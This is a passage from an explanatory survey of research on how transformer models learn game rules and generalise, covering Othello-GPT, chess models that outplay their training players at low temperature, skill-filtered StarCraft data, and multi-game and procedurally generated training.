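We can conclude little from these results about whether 8 layers are enough for Othello. The width of the general construction grows with the number of states, and an Othello board has around 10³⁰ conceivable arrangements. A network of practical size therefore has to exploit the structure of the game or rely on rules that are usually right.

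Transformers can also learn shortcuts through training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 such systems, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every system, the best network reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind.

The networks did much worse on other kinds of sequences. In one task, they had to report whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. A step-by-step solution needs to store only one bit. A shallow network can instead count the ones at once and convert the count to "odd" or "even", but it has to learn the right answer for each count. In training, each digit was a one with probability 1/2, so about 99.8% of full-length strings contained between 35 and 65 ones. Accuracy dropped when test strings contained unusual numbers of ones or were longer than the training strings.

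This shows that training data can cover every situation and still lack diversity that matters to the network. Both states, odd and even, came up constantly in training, but the data lacked variety in the count, which the network's method apparently relied on even though the rules don't require it. Something similar may explain why chess models break down after 150 moves and why the taxi model trained on random walks fails on long trips.

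Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by having transformers write out intermediate states and favour recent inputs. These networks learned the step-by-step solution and stayed accurate on unusual counts and longer strings.

Transformers can also learn compact parallel algorithms. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track the order of objects after a series of swaps. The models consistently learned one of two methods. One combines swaps in groups, much as in Liu and colleagues' construction. The other first rules out some orders based on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, then combines swaps to find the right one. The researchers could predict and control which method a model learned.

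Othello moves may be harder to compress than swaps. Any series of swaps can be summarized briefly by the rearrangement it produces, but the combined effect of ten Othello moves depends on the board before them and may have no comparably short description. That could be why researchers have found local rules in Othello-GPT but no compact algorithm for computing the board.

### Chess engines and a missing comparison

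A network can contain a general algorithm and still produce outputs that don't follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose network trains on games against itself. Earlier research had found that this network looks ahead to future moves. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles for which the right move was the top choice at a middle layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead still worked in these positions, but the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counter this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

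Safe play presumably works well in most of the network's training games, so this looks like a general method being overridden by a habit that fits common positions. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found that Leela evaluates different candidate moves through largely parallel pathways. In one position, it gave checkmate in one move a probability of only 28.8%, which the researchers traced to excessive weight on a defensive pawn.

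No study seems to have compared the circuits that Othello or chess networks learn from narrow data with those they learn from broad data. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) compares skill settings within one trained network. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) varies the breadth of the data from 8 to 1,024 sources of random sequences, which are much simpler than games. It finds that networks that memorise have different attention patterns from networks that generalise. Beckmann and colleagues compare taxi models trained on different kinds of routes, mainly by how well each model represents the map and tracks its position.

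The comparison should be possible in Othello, because the championship and random-play copies of Othello-GPT have the same design. Researchers could count how many of the 1,036 patterns have a matching neuron in each copy. If a network needs examples of each local rule to learn it, the neurons missing from the championship copy should mostly be those for patterns that are rare in expert games. If that copy has most of the neurons but still makes illegal moves after a detour, the fault probably lies in how it computes the board. A third copy, trained on only 112,000 random games, would help show whether any difference comes from the variety of the games or just their number.

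## Mixed-skill and expert-only game collections

The comparisons so far have mostly been between random and purposeful play, but purposeful players also vary widely in skill. Large collections of human games usually include players from beginners to masters, so anyone training a model to play well has to decide whether to keep the beginners' games. Removing them gives the model better moves to copy, but fewer games and less variety.

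### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang and colleagues filtered out strong players instead of weak ones. They applied rating caps of 1000, 1300 and 1500 to about a billion Lichess games and trained a 50-million-parameter transformer on each of the three resulting collections. The average Lichess player is rated around 1500. The models read each game as text, one character at a time, and never received the players' ratings.

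To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish at three settings, which they had rated at 1552, 1842 and 2142. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though the paper puts the first at about 1450 in one place. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent is expected to score about 93%, so the first model should easily beat anyone it learned from. The researchers call outperforming the players in the training data transcendence. The model with a cap of 1500 did not achieve it and played about as well as the people in its data.

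The first two models surpassed their players only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest outputs. If the model gives move *a* the probability p(a), then at temperature τ it plays the move with probability

p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 the model plays moves as often as it predicts them, and as τ approaches 0 it always plays the likeliest one. The researchers tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. They also took positions from 100 games by the model with a cap of 1000 and used Stockfish to evaluate the moves it would choose at three of these temperatures:

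| Temperature | Stockfish's best move | One of its top three | One of its top five | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% | 40.0% |

An average gain of only about two percentage points could account for such a big difference in rating because it applies at every move. It also came mostly from large gains in a few positions, presumably those where a blunder would have lost the game.

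### Imitation as a majority vote

Suppose *k* players each contribute equally to the data in every position, and player *i* chooses move *a* in position *s* with probability fᵢ(a|s). The lowest possible loss goes to a model that reproduces their average:

f̄(a|s) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(a|s)

Let R be the average quality of the chosen moves, such as the chance of winning after them. Because R is an average over moves, the model's score at temperature 1 is the average of the players' scores:

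R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

A perfect imitator that samples at temperature 1 therefore cannot beat the best player in its data. Lowering the temperature makes this possible, because the imitator more often plays the likeliest move under f̄, which is the move that would win a vote among the players.

Suppose a position has seven legal moves, and each player chooses the best one with probability 0.4 and each of the other six with probability 0.1. Every player is wrong 60% of the time, but the best move is still the most common, so a model that learns these probabilities and always plays the most likely move is always right.

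Now suppose the players tend to make the same mistake. They choose the best move with probability 0.4, a tempting but bad capture with probability 0.5, and one other bad move with probability 0.1. Lowering the temperature now makes the model worse:

| Temperature | Chance of the best move, scattered mistakes | Chance of the best move, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
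| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The best move has to be more popular than the most popular mistake, so adding more players with the same weakness would not help.

A single player with the probabilities in the scattered-mistakes example would produce the same data, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can surpass a single player whose errors are random. Having different players helps when each repeatedly makes a different mistake. If one player chooses the best move 40% of the time and bad move X 60% of the time, a low-temperature copy of that player always plays X. If a second player chooses the best move 40% of the time and bad move Y 60% of the time, the average of the two gives 40% to the best move and 30% each to X and Y, so a low-temperature model trained on both always plays the best move.

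Specialists can also complement each other. Suppose each of ten players always finds the best move in a different tenth of all positions and picks at random among 30 legal moves elsewhere. Averaged across the players, the best move in any position has a probability of about 13%, and every other move has 3%. A model that learned these averages and always chose the most likely move would play perfectly in every position.

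Real chess fits this account only loosely. After about move 15, nearly every position in the collection is unique, so there is only one recorded move to learn from. The network has to pool evidence from positions it treats as similar, and the theory assumes that it does this well. The researchers also say that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. A model can therefore outplay everyone in its data by making their mistakes less often, without having learned a better strategy.

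### Why the third model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. They measure diversity as the entropy of the players' moves in a position, divided by the logarithm of the number of legal moves so that it runs from 0 to 1. In samples of a million games from each collection, average diversity over roughly 3,000 common positions fell as the rating cap rose.

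They interpret this to mean that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. This is plausible if many stronger players still make the same mistakes. It also makes sense that entropy falls with skill. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that there are usually few ways to solve a problem optimally but many ways to solve it moderately well.

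But entropy is a poor measure of whether a vote will work. The entropy of the average player splits into two parts:

H(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ) + (1/k) Σᵢ KL(fᵢ ‖ f̄)

The first part of the total entropy measures how inconsistent each player is, and the second measures how much the players differ from each other. In the example with bad moves X and Y, these are 0.97 and 0.60 bits. The chess study measured only the total, so its result doesn't distinguish a varied group of players from a group of similar players who all play erratically. Many players may also share the same mistake even when entropy is high.

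A simpler explanation is that 1500 may be about the limit for a network of this size that has to work out the board from text. That would also explain why all three models seem to have ended up at roughly 1500, whatever their cap. Training a larger network on the games below 1500 would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The evidence for the vote itself is stronger, since the effect has also appeared in a very different network. Maia 1 is a convolutional network (a design originally developed for images) trained on games between players rated 1100 to 1200. According to Zhang and colleagues, it consistently plays at about 1500, which inspired their study.

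### Varying the teachers without varying the amount of data

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea with facts instead of chess moves, which let them control exactly what each expert got wrong. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each held some true and some false beliefs about them, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on text written from those beliefs.

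In one experiment, every expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. On average, 20 experts agreed on the right answer to a question, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. At temperature 1, the model was only about as accurate as a single expert.

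The training set always contained 10 million samples, regardless of the number of experts, so the benefit of more experts did not come from more data. Each expert's false beliefs were also fixed, so a model trained on one expert would not have corrected them by taking the likeliest answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of varied teachers than the chess study. However, the experts' errors were independent by design, and human players' errors often aren't.

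The taxonomy also covers a way for a model to surpass teachers who share mistakes. People often say more about subjects they know well, so more of the data on each subject can come from the teacher who knows it better. Suppose two chess players each find the best move 90% of the time in their favourite opening and 30% of the time in the other's. On an equal mix of the two openings, each is right 60% of the time. If each contributes 80% of the recorded moves in their favourite opening, a model that copies the data exactly is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time. The model beats both players even at temperature 1. The earlier proof ruled this out only under the assumption that everyone contributes equally everywhere.

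Abreu and colleagues tested this with experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it was higher when the experts kept more closely to their specialities.

Combining knowledge from different experts was much harder. The researchers asked questions that required two facts, when no single expert knew both. A billion-parameter language model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, even though it had learned nearly all the individual facts. Rewording the single facts in varied ways raised the score only to 37%. The score passed 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step.

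### Filtering StarCraft players by skill

These results suggest that weak players' games can be surprisingly useful training data, but they don't show that a mixed collection is better than an expert one. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) compared the two in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. They trained networks to copy human players and tested them against the strongest built-in computer opponent that doesn't get unfair advantages. Each game gives two training episodes, one from each player's side.

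| Main training data | Episodes | Fine-tuning data | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings above 3500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | None | 84% |
| Ratings above 6000, wins and losses | 64,894 | None | 65% |
| Ratings above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | None | 51% |
| Ratings above 3500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | Ratings above 6200, wins only (21,836 episodes) | 89% |

Training only on the best players' games made the network much worse. Even the broad collection was fairly selective, since a rating of 3500 put a player in the top 22%, so the results provide no evidence about beginners.

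Filtering changed the amount of data as well as its diversity. The collection with ratings above 6000 had about 43 times fewer episodes than the broad one, and keeping only wins halved that number. Most of the networks in the study trained on 10 billion observations, which would mean about three passes through the broad collection and more than 100 through the high-skill one. That much repetition encourages memorising. Mathieu and colleagues attribute the lower win rates to the smaller number of episodes.

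Another experiment reduced the broad collection without filtering by skill. A network trained on 10% of it, about 278,000 episodes, did nearly as well as one trained on all of it, but cutting the data further hurt performance considerably. That 10% is still more than four times the size of the high-skill collection. No network was trained on 65,000 episodes drawn at random from the broad collection. If such a network won less than 65% of its games, expert episodes would be more useful per episode, and the advantage of the broad collection would come from its size.

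The networks also received each player's rating as an input during training, and the researchers set this input to the highest value when the networks played. The network trained on the broad collection was therefore set to imitate the best players rather than the average one. The comparison shows that a network imitates strong players better if it has also learned from weaker ones, at least when there are few strong players to learn from.

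Chess researchers use the same approach to avoid discarding data. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia-2, a single network that takes both players' ratings, grouped into 11 categories, as inputs and adjusts its predictions to match. The training program in *Chessformer* (2026) instead sorts games into 22 rating bands and samples the bands about equally, because weak players' games would otherwise dominate.

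No published study seems to have compared mixed-skill and expert-only games at equal dataset size. Filtering out weaker play also shrinks the training set, so comparisons often confound skill with size. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025), for example, trained one network to imitate only the winners' decisions, which halved its training set.

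In the closest controlled test, a robotics study, *Geometric Entropy* (2026) varied how much the paths of demonstrated movements differed while keeping the number of demonstrations the same. A moderate amount of variety worked best, and the best amount fell as the number of demonstrations grew. The paper explains that a large collection already covers many starting conditions, so extra variety mostly makes it less clear which movement to copy. If games work the same way, expert filtering should become more attractive as collections grow. The result may not carry over, though, because taking different paths to the same goal is different from playing at different skill levels.

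### Broad training first, experts afterwards

The best result in the StarCraft table came from a network trained first on all players' games, then fine-tuned at a lower learning rate on wins by the very best players. Fine-tuning on those 21,836 episodes raised its win rate from 84% to 89%, although a network trained only on a larger set of wins won just 51%. Presumably the network learns how the game works from the broad data, and fine-tuning then only has to shift its choices.

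Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 also raised the win rate, from 84% to 88% for the broadly trained network and from 90% to 95% for the fine-tuned one (in a separate set of measurements). This would be expected if a vote were removing some of the players' errors, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

A similar approach worked in a fighting game. Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026), in *Faynt*, trained networks on about 840,000 replays of Super Smash Bros. Melee, then continued training on a mix that increasingly favoured wins by top-ranked players. After this second stage, a network with 10 million parameters won 69.7% of games against a set of other programs, while a network with 75 million parameters that had only the first stage of training won 45.4%.

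The smaller network was slightly worse at predicting the moves of players in general, but it won more often. The networks' ranking by win rate matched their ranking by loss measured only on high-ranked winners. Average prediction loss over a mixed collection can therefore be a misleading measure of how well a model plays.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the expert games. The smaller network also trained on the larger one's predictions, after the larger one had completed the expert stage. In the first round of further training, about 90% of the drop in overall loss occurred before any filtering, while the networks were training on the ordinary mix at a lower learning rate.

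Fine-tuning can also be too narrow. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that attempts to fine-tune a chess model on individual players' games mostly failed. Most of the players had between 60,000 and 730,000 recorded positions, compared with 78 billion in the original training data. A model that had learned to follow written instructions picked up some of each player's style, and it matched all ten players better when given the right name than a wrong one.

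In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), language models that copied stronger players won more often at first, but the benefit shrank once the skill gap became large. The paper suggests that the strategies of much stronger players may differ too much from the learner's own.

### Playing well and coping with unfamiliar positions

A vote among players removes errors only where their choices, in the same position or similar ones, favour a good move. It adds no coverage of positions none of them would reach. Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model always took its most likely token, so it had the full benefit of any vote, but still failed far more often after long random openings than after familiar ones. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the rules in general.

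Weak players' games might also help a model handle unfamiliar positions, because blunders lead to positions that experts avoid, such as those with an exposed king or an undefended queen. Training on these games gives a model examples of legal moves and opponents' responses in such positions. This broader coverage would help even if the players' mistakes were too similar for a vote to remove.

The StarCraft study includes a measure called robustness, based on each network's result against its hardest opponent. Fine-tuning on expert games raised this from 25% to 36%. But all the opponents were competent, so the measure mostly reflects playing strength and doesn't show how well the fine-tuned network would handle an opponent who does something absurd.

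A dataset can have the coverage of mixed-skill play without its mistakes if a stronger player evaluates the moves in positions taken from mixed-skill games. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built such a dataset, ChessBench, from 10 million games, using Stockfish to evaluate the legal moves. The same design could separate the effects of skill filtering on which positions appear in the data and on the quality of the moves. Researchers could take equal numbers of positions from weak and strong players' games, label them all with Stockfish, and test the resulting models after random openings. Any difference would then come from the positions, since the labels would be of the same quality.

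## Training on more levels, rules and games

The games in ChessBench vary widely, but they all start from the same position and follow the same rules. Mészáros and colleagues trained their chess model on this dataset and tested it on two chess variants. Their results give a baseline for how well a model can adapt after training on only one type of game.

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order that is the same for both players. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no other pieces, not even a king. White must still checkmate Black, but Black wins by capturing everything White has.

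The model played tournaments against Stockfish at its five weakest settings, except in Horde, where it played a version of Stockfish that supports variants. It also played people and programs on Lichess, which rates each kind of chess separately.

| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in tournaments | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Place among six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
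| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Share of Lichess players it outranked | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |

The model followed the rules fairly well. It made an illegal move about once in 1,250 moves in standard chess, once in 160 in Chess960 and once in 25 in Horde. In puzzles with unusual sets of pieces, its only illegal moves involved pinned pieces, which cannot move without exposing their own king. It made this mistake in 4 of the 342 puzzle positions with a pinned piece.

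The model's strategy adapted less well. In standard chess it finished 115 rating points above Stockfish's level 2, but in Chess960 it finished 124 points below the same opponent. Stockfish at full strength played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the model must have played worse in the positions that followed.

On Lichess, the model did about as well in Chess960 as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so the shuffled starting position puts both sides at a disadvantage. Stockfish, by contrast, searches for the best move the same way from any starting position.

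In Horde, the model won 76 of 250 tournament games as Black but only 31 of 250 as White, although it had never been trained on Black's goal. The researchers take this as a sign that it learned the value of capturing pieces. But capturing undefended pieces also helps in standard chess, so the model may not have adapted to the new goal.

### More levels of one game

Training on more than one version of a game might narrow this gap. The simplest way to add variety is to keep the rules and change the levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. CoinRun is one of them. For each game, they trained agents by reinforcement learning on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on new levels.

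Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so an agent with 100 levels averaged 2 million steps on each, and one with 100,000 levels averaged 2,000. Holding total training fixed makes this a cleaner test of diversity than most comparisons of game collections.

In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

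In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved scores on the training levels. In supervised learning, a larger training set is usually harder to fit because there is more to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the improvement to an implicit curriculum, in which what an agent learns on easier levels can help it on harder ones. This works only if skills carry over between training levels, so the higher training scores are also a sign of generalisation.

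The effect may be weaker for models trained to predict the next move in recorded games, because they are shown the recorded move in every position, however hard the level. A reinforcement learner gets little useful feedback on a level that is far too hard for it.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in many older video games. Each attempt began at the first level and ended when the agent failed. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most games but rarely got past the 20th. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general.

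A model that already knows a lot may have less need for a large number of training levels. *Odysseus* (2026) describes a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) trained by reinforcement learning on five levels of Super Mario Land. It improved on five unseen levels of that game and showed signs of generalising to a different game, Super Mario Bros. The Procgen agents, by contrast, had to learn everything from their training levels, including how to recognise objects on the screen.

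Generating more levels also adds variety only in the features that the generator varies, so the CoinRun agents did not learn to go for the coin from new layouts alone.

### Two sets of rules in one network

Changing the rules is a bigger step because the right move in one game can be illegal in another. Training on several games can produce positive transfer, where practice at one game improves results in another, or interference, where it makes them worse.

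Chawla and colleagues trained networks with the same design as Othello-GPT on 20 million random games of one version of Othello, or on 20 million games of each of two versions. Besides standard Othello, they used a variant that flips only the two outermost trapped discs and another that removes trapped discs. The removal variant also has a different starting board and allows any move next to one of the player's own discs. A fourth version keeps the standard rules but scrambles the tokens, so that each token stands for a different square.

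The table shows how well each network's predictions matched the true probabilities, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Game | Trained alone | Trained with another game |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.995 | 0.991–0.992 |
| Only the outermost two discs flip | 0.988 | 0.983–0.984 |
| Trapped discs disappear | 0.997 | 0.995–0.996 |
| Scrambled tokens | 0.994 | 0.991 |

Adding a second game lowered every score, but by no more than 0.005, or about half a percent. The games interfered slightly with each other, and there was no sign of positive transfer. But the test was unlikely to show transfer, because the networks already had 20 million examples of each game and scored close to the maximum. A network trained on 20 million games of standard Othello and only 20,000 of a variant might well benefit from what the two have in common.

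The network's representations of the two games had much in common. Chawla and colleagues trained separate linear probes to read the board in each game, then compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity between standard Othello and the outermost-disc variant was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. The similarity between standard Othello and the removal variant was about 0.67, but it rose above 0.90 in most layers after the researchers rotated one set of directions to fit the other. Random directions reached only 0.68 after the same procedure.

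The shared directions also affected the network's predictions. When the researchers used a probe trained on standard Othello to edit the network's representation of the board in a variant game, the predicted moves changed almost as accurately as with a probe trained on that variant.

With scrambled tokens, the directions for the two games had a similarity of only 0.03, but a rotation raised this to 0.98. The network had apparently learned the same kind of board for both games, even though the same token meant different squares in each.

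### How the network chooses the rules

No token tells the network which game it is predicting. Standard Othello and the outermost-disc variant produce the same board until a move traps three or more discs in a line, and many sequences remain legal in both games after that. The best prediction then combines the legal moves of both games, weighted by how likely each game is. For a sequence *s* and a possible move *x*,

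P(x | s) = Σ_g P(g | s) × [1 if x is legal in game g, otherwise 0] / (number of legal moves in g)

Suppose a sequence has an 80% chance of coming from standard Othello, which allows 8 moves, and a 20% chance of coming from the variant, which allows 10. A move legal in both should get a probability of 0.8/8 + 0.2/10 = 12%, a move legal only in standard Othello 10%, and a move legal only in the variant 2%.

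To make this prediction, the network needs to estimate which game it is in. Probes for this estimate did no better in the first four layers than a baseline that used only the raw moves, but were about 90% accurate from the fifth layer on. Chawla and colleagues traced the estimate to a small circuit. Neurons in the fourth layer respond to squares where the two games would have different discs, and hardly at all to others. In the fifth layer, one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the sequence) then makes the result available to later layers.

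The researchers tested the circuit on moves that are legal in only one of the two games. Normally, 48% of the probability on such moves went to those legal in standard Othello. Adjusting the circuit's activations could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%. Disabling the circuit still left 96.4% of the total probability on legal moves, down from 99.9%, but the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%.

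The network handled the removal variant differently because games of that variant soon become illegal in standard Othello. Of 20 million random games, only about 19,500 would still be legal at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. On longer sequences that were legal in both games, the network mostly stopped tracking the variant's board. The probe for that board was only about 67% accurate, while the probe for the standard board was about 99% accurate.

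This is a sensible way to reduce the loss, since such sequences almost always come from standard Othello. It is another example of a network failing to learn something its training games rarely require. Half of those games came from the variant, but they contained almost no long sequences legal in both games.

These experiments used only one size of network and only pairs of games, mixed in equal proportions. They didn't test whether learning two sets of rules makes a third easier to learn.

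### Do rule variants help in unseen games?

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, did test unseen games. They first trained programs to play board games through self-play. They then converted the programs' searches into text that explains a good move, often by comparing it with an alternative, and trained language models on this text. In their main method, the language model answers without seeing the explanation, and a frozen copy that sees it provides target probabilities for each token of the answer.

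To test whether diverse rules help, the researchers made nine variants of each of five games. In Connect 4, for example, a variant might lock one column or count only lines in certain directions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for 1,000 steps with or without the variants. They then tested it on 15 other board games, scoring a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and on six sets of mathematics problems.

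| | Before training | Base games | With rule variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on 15 unseen games | 15.0% | 39.9% | 42.4% |
| Legal moves in unseen games | 65.0% | 75.1% | 77.3% |
| Mathematics average | 24.1 | 36.6 | 39.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the base games, and the variants add about 2.5 points to each score. The model trained with variants scored higher on all three measures every time the researchers tested it. This is some evidence that the two models really differ, but not much evidence about variants in general, because all of the tests seem to compare the same two training runs.

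Molfetta and colleagues list only one random seed for this kind of training, and the gain is smaller than the effect of some routine choices. Across the settings they tried when tuning the method, the final mathematics average ranged from 31.5 to 36.6, excluding one setting that made training collapse. In one case, doubling the number of training steps lowered the average from 36.2 to 33.2. The settings chosen for the main experiments scored 36.6 there but 31.9 in the tuning experiments, which used a different evaluation set-up.

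The gain on unseen games is also hard to distinguish from luck. If the results of individual games are independent, each model would have to play about 3,000 games before a gap of 2.5 points was twice its standard error. The base model's reported win rate of 45% is also higher than its score of 39.9%, although a score that gives credit for draws as well as wins should be at least as high as the win rate on the same games. The researchers may have averaged the two figures differently.

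The comparison may not isolate the effect of the variants either. The base-game scores are identical to those of the study's main model, which trained on four games, including a simplified Othello. The variants came from a separate set of five games, which didn't include Othello. If the base scores come from the main model, the two models trained on different base games as well as different numbers of variants.

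It therefore seems plausible that the rule variants helped a little, but it wouldn't be surprising if several more training runs showed no benefit.

Two more results weaken the case that the mathematics scores reflect general reasoning. The same training with moves from a simple rule-following program, without any search, raised the average from 24.1 to 33.9, more than three quarters of the gain from the base games. A larger model that already reasoned at length before answering hardly improved, from 74.9 to 75.0. Much of the smaller model's improvement may have come from learning to work through a problem and give a final answer in the required format.

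### One model for 41 Atari games

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a single transformer on 41 Atari games and held out five others. The 4.1 billion steps of training data came from agents that were still learning, so they ranged from beginner to expert play.

Copying all of this play would produce many bad moves. The transformer therefore first predicts how many points the player will score in the rest of the game, and then predicts an action given that number. When it plays, the researchers shift the predicted points upwards. They choose a future score R with log-probability

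log P(R) + 10 × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low) + constant

where R_low and R_high are the ends of the allowed range. This makes the highest score about 22,000 times more likely, relative to the lowest, than the model's own prediction would. The model's prediction still matters, so the method mostly picks scores that are high but plausible.

The transformer reached 126% of the human score, averaged over the middle half of the 41 games, compared with 101% for the play in its training data. Agents trained on a single game each still did better. Interference between games may explain some of this gap, but some of the single-game agents also used different training methods.

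Lee and colleagues then kept only the best 10% of the recorded games as expert data. A version of the transformer that only copied actions did better when trained on the expert data alone, while the version that also predicted future points did better with all of the data. Weak play seems more useful when a model can tell it apart from strong play, as with the StarCraft networks that received each player's rating.

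To measure transfer, the researchers fine-tuned their models on recorded play from each held-out game, using 1% of the usual amount. An agent trained with a standard offline reinforcement learning method showed positive transfer, doing better when it had first trained on the other 41 games than when it started from scratch. The transformer did even better.

The study doesn't show how much the number of games matters, because the researchers always trained on the same 41. They also didn't test the models on the held-out games without fine-tuning.

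### Varying the number of games

In *Code2Logic*, Tong, Tang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of training games while keeping the amount of data about the same. They wrote programs that generate questions about pictures of games, such as where the player in a box-pushing puzzle will be after a series of moves. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on about 5,000 questions from 4, 10 or 20 games.

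Training on more games generally gave better results. With 20 games, the model improved by 1.8 percentage points on unseen games and by 1.2 on general tests of visual reasoning. The total number of questions stayed about the same as games were added, so the benefit can't come from a larger dataset.

The gains are small, though, and depend partly on which games the researchers added. A larger set is more likely to include a game that resembles a test game. To separate this effect from a general benefit of variety, researchers would need to train models on several different sets of 4 and 10 games.

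Tong and colleagues also varied the number of questions while keeping the number of training steps the same. On the general tests, one pass through 5,000 questions worked better than five passes through 1,000 or ten passes through 500. New questions therefore helped more than repeated ones, even when they came from the same games.

### When diversity helps only after adaptation

These tests all varied the number of training games and measured the model on a new game without further training on it. Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) found in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* that testing this way can completely hide the benefit of diversity.

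One study used ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal for themselves. The screen is a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The study's network, a 35-million-parameter transformer, predicts the next screen from the last three screens and actions. In a new game, it follows a recording of a person playing. After each prediction, it receives the true screen and trains for 20 steps on the game so far.

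Most cells stay the same from one screen to the next, so a program that just copies the last screen gets 98.8% of cells right. The researchers therefore scored only the cells that each rule of the game changes. The table shows the average accuracy over roughly the first 100 times that a rule comes into play, for 69 rules in 20 games:

| Pretrained on other games | Keeps training in the new game | Accuracy |
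|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 73.8% |
| No | Yes | 36.8% |
| Yes | No | 18.4% |

The network was far more accurate with both pretraining and further training on the new game than with either alone. But when the researchers withheld every example of one rule from the further training, the network predicted that rule about as badly as if it had not trained on the new game at all.

Onoda and colleagues then pretrained copies of a similar network, some on all the recordings from 2, 4, 8, 16 or 20 games and others on a limited number of recordings from each of the 20 games. They tested every copy on five other games.

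Before any training on the new games, no copy predicted more than 3% of screens exactly. From this result alone, someone could easily have concluded that the number of pretraining games made no difference.

The advantage of broader pretraining appeared after the networks had trained on each new game for 1,000 steps. The error on changed cells fell from 35.2% with 2 pretraining games to 31.5% with 8, then levelled off, but the share of screens with at least one wrong cell kept falling up to 20 games. A screen also counts as wrong if the network changes a cell that should have stayed the same, so the games beyond the first 8 may mainly have taught it which cells to leave unchanged. Alternatively, the same number of errors may have become concentrated in fewer screens.

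With a similar amount of pretraining data, using a few recordings from each of 20 games usually led to fewer wrong screens than using all the recordings from a smaller number of games, except with the smallest amount of data. Adding more than two recordings per game helped little.

The experiment doesn't establish eight games as a general threshold, because it used only one pretraining run for each copy and five test games. The researchers also tuned the further training on those five games, so the absolute error rates may be somewhat too low.

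The largest general game-playing models have produced similar evidence of a head start. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model trained to copy players' actions from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, it completed up to 52% more tasks than models trained from scratch. The 52% is a best-case relative gain, equivalent to raising a success rate from 25% to 38%. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the number of games from that of the amount of video.

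A model can adapt to a new game without changing its weights. Onoda and colleagues also gave a general language model, Qwen3.8-Flash, the recording so far as text and asked it to predict the next screen. It reached 46.7% accuracy on the same measure, better than their own network without pretraining. A version of their network with fixed weights and a memory carried from step to step reached only 23.8%. The researchers leave open whether pretraining on a much wider range of games would let a network learn new rules from the recording alone.

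### What the adapted network learns

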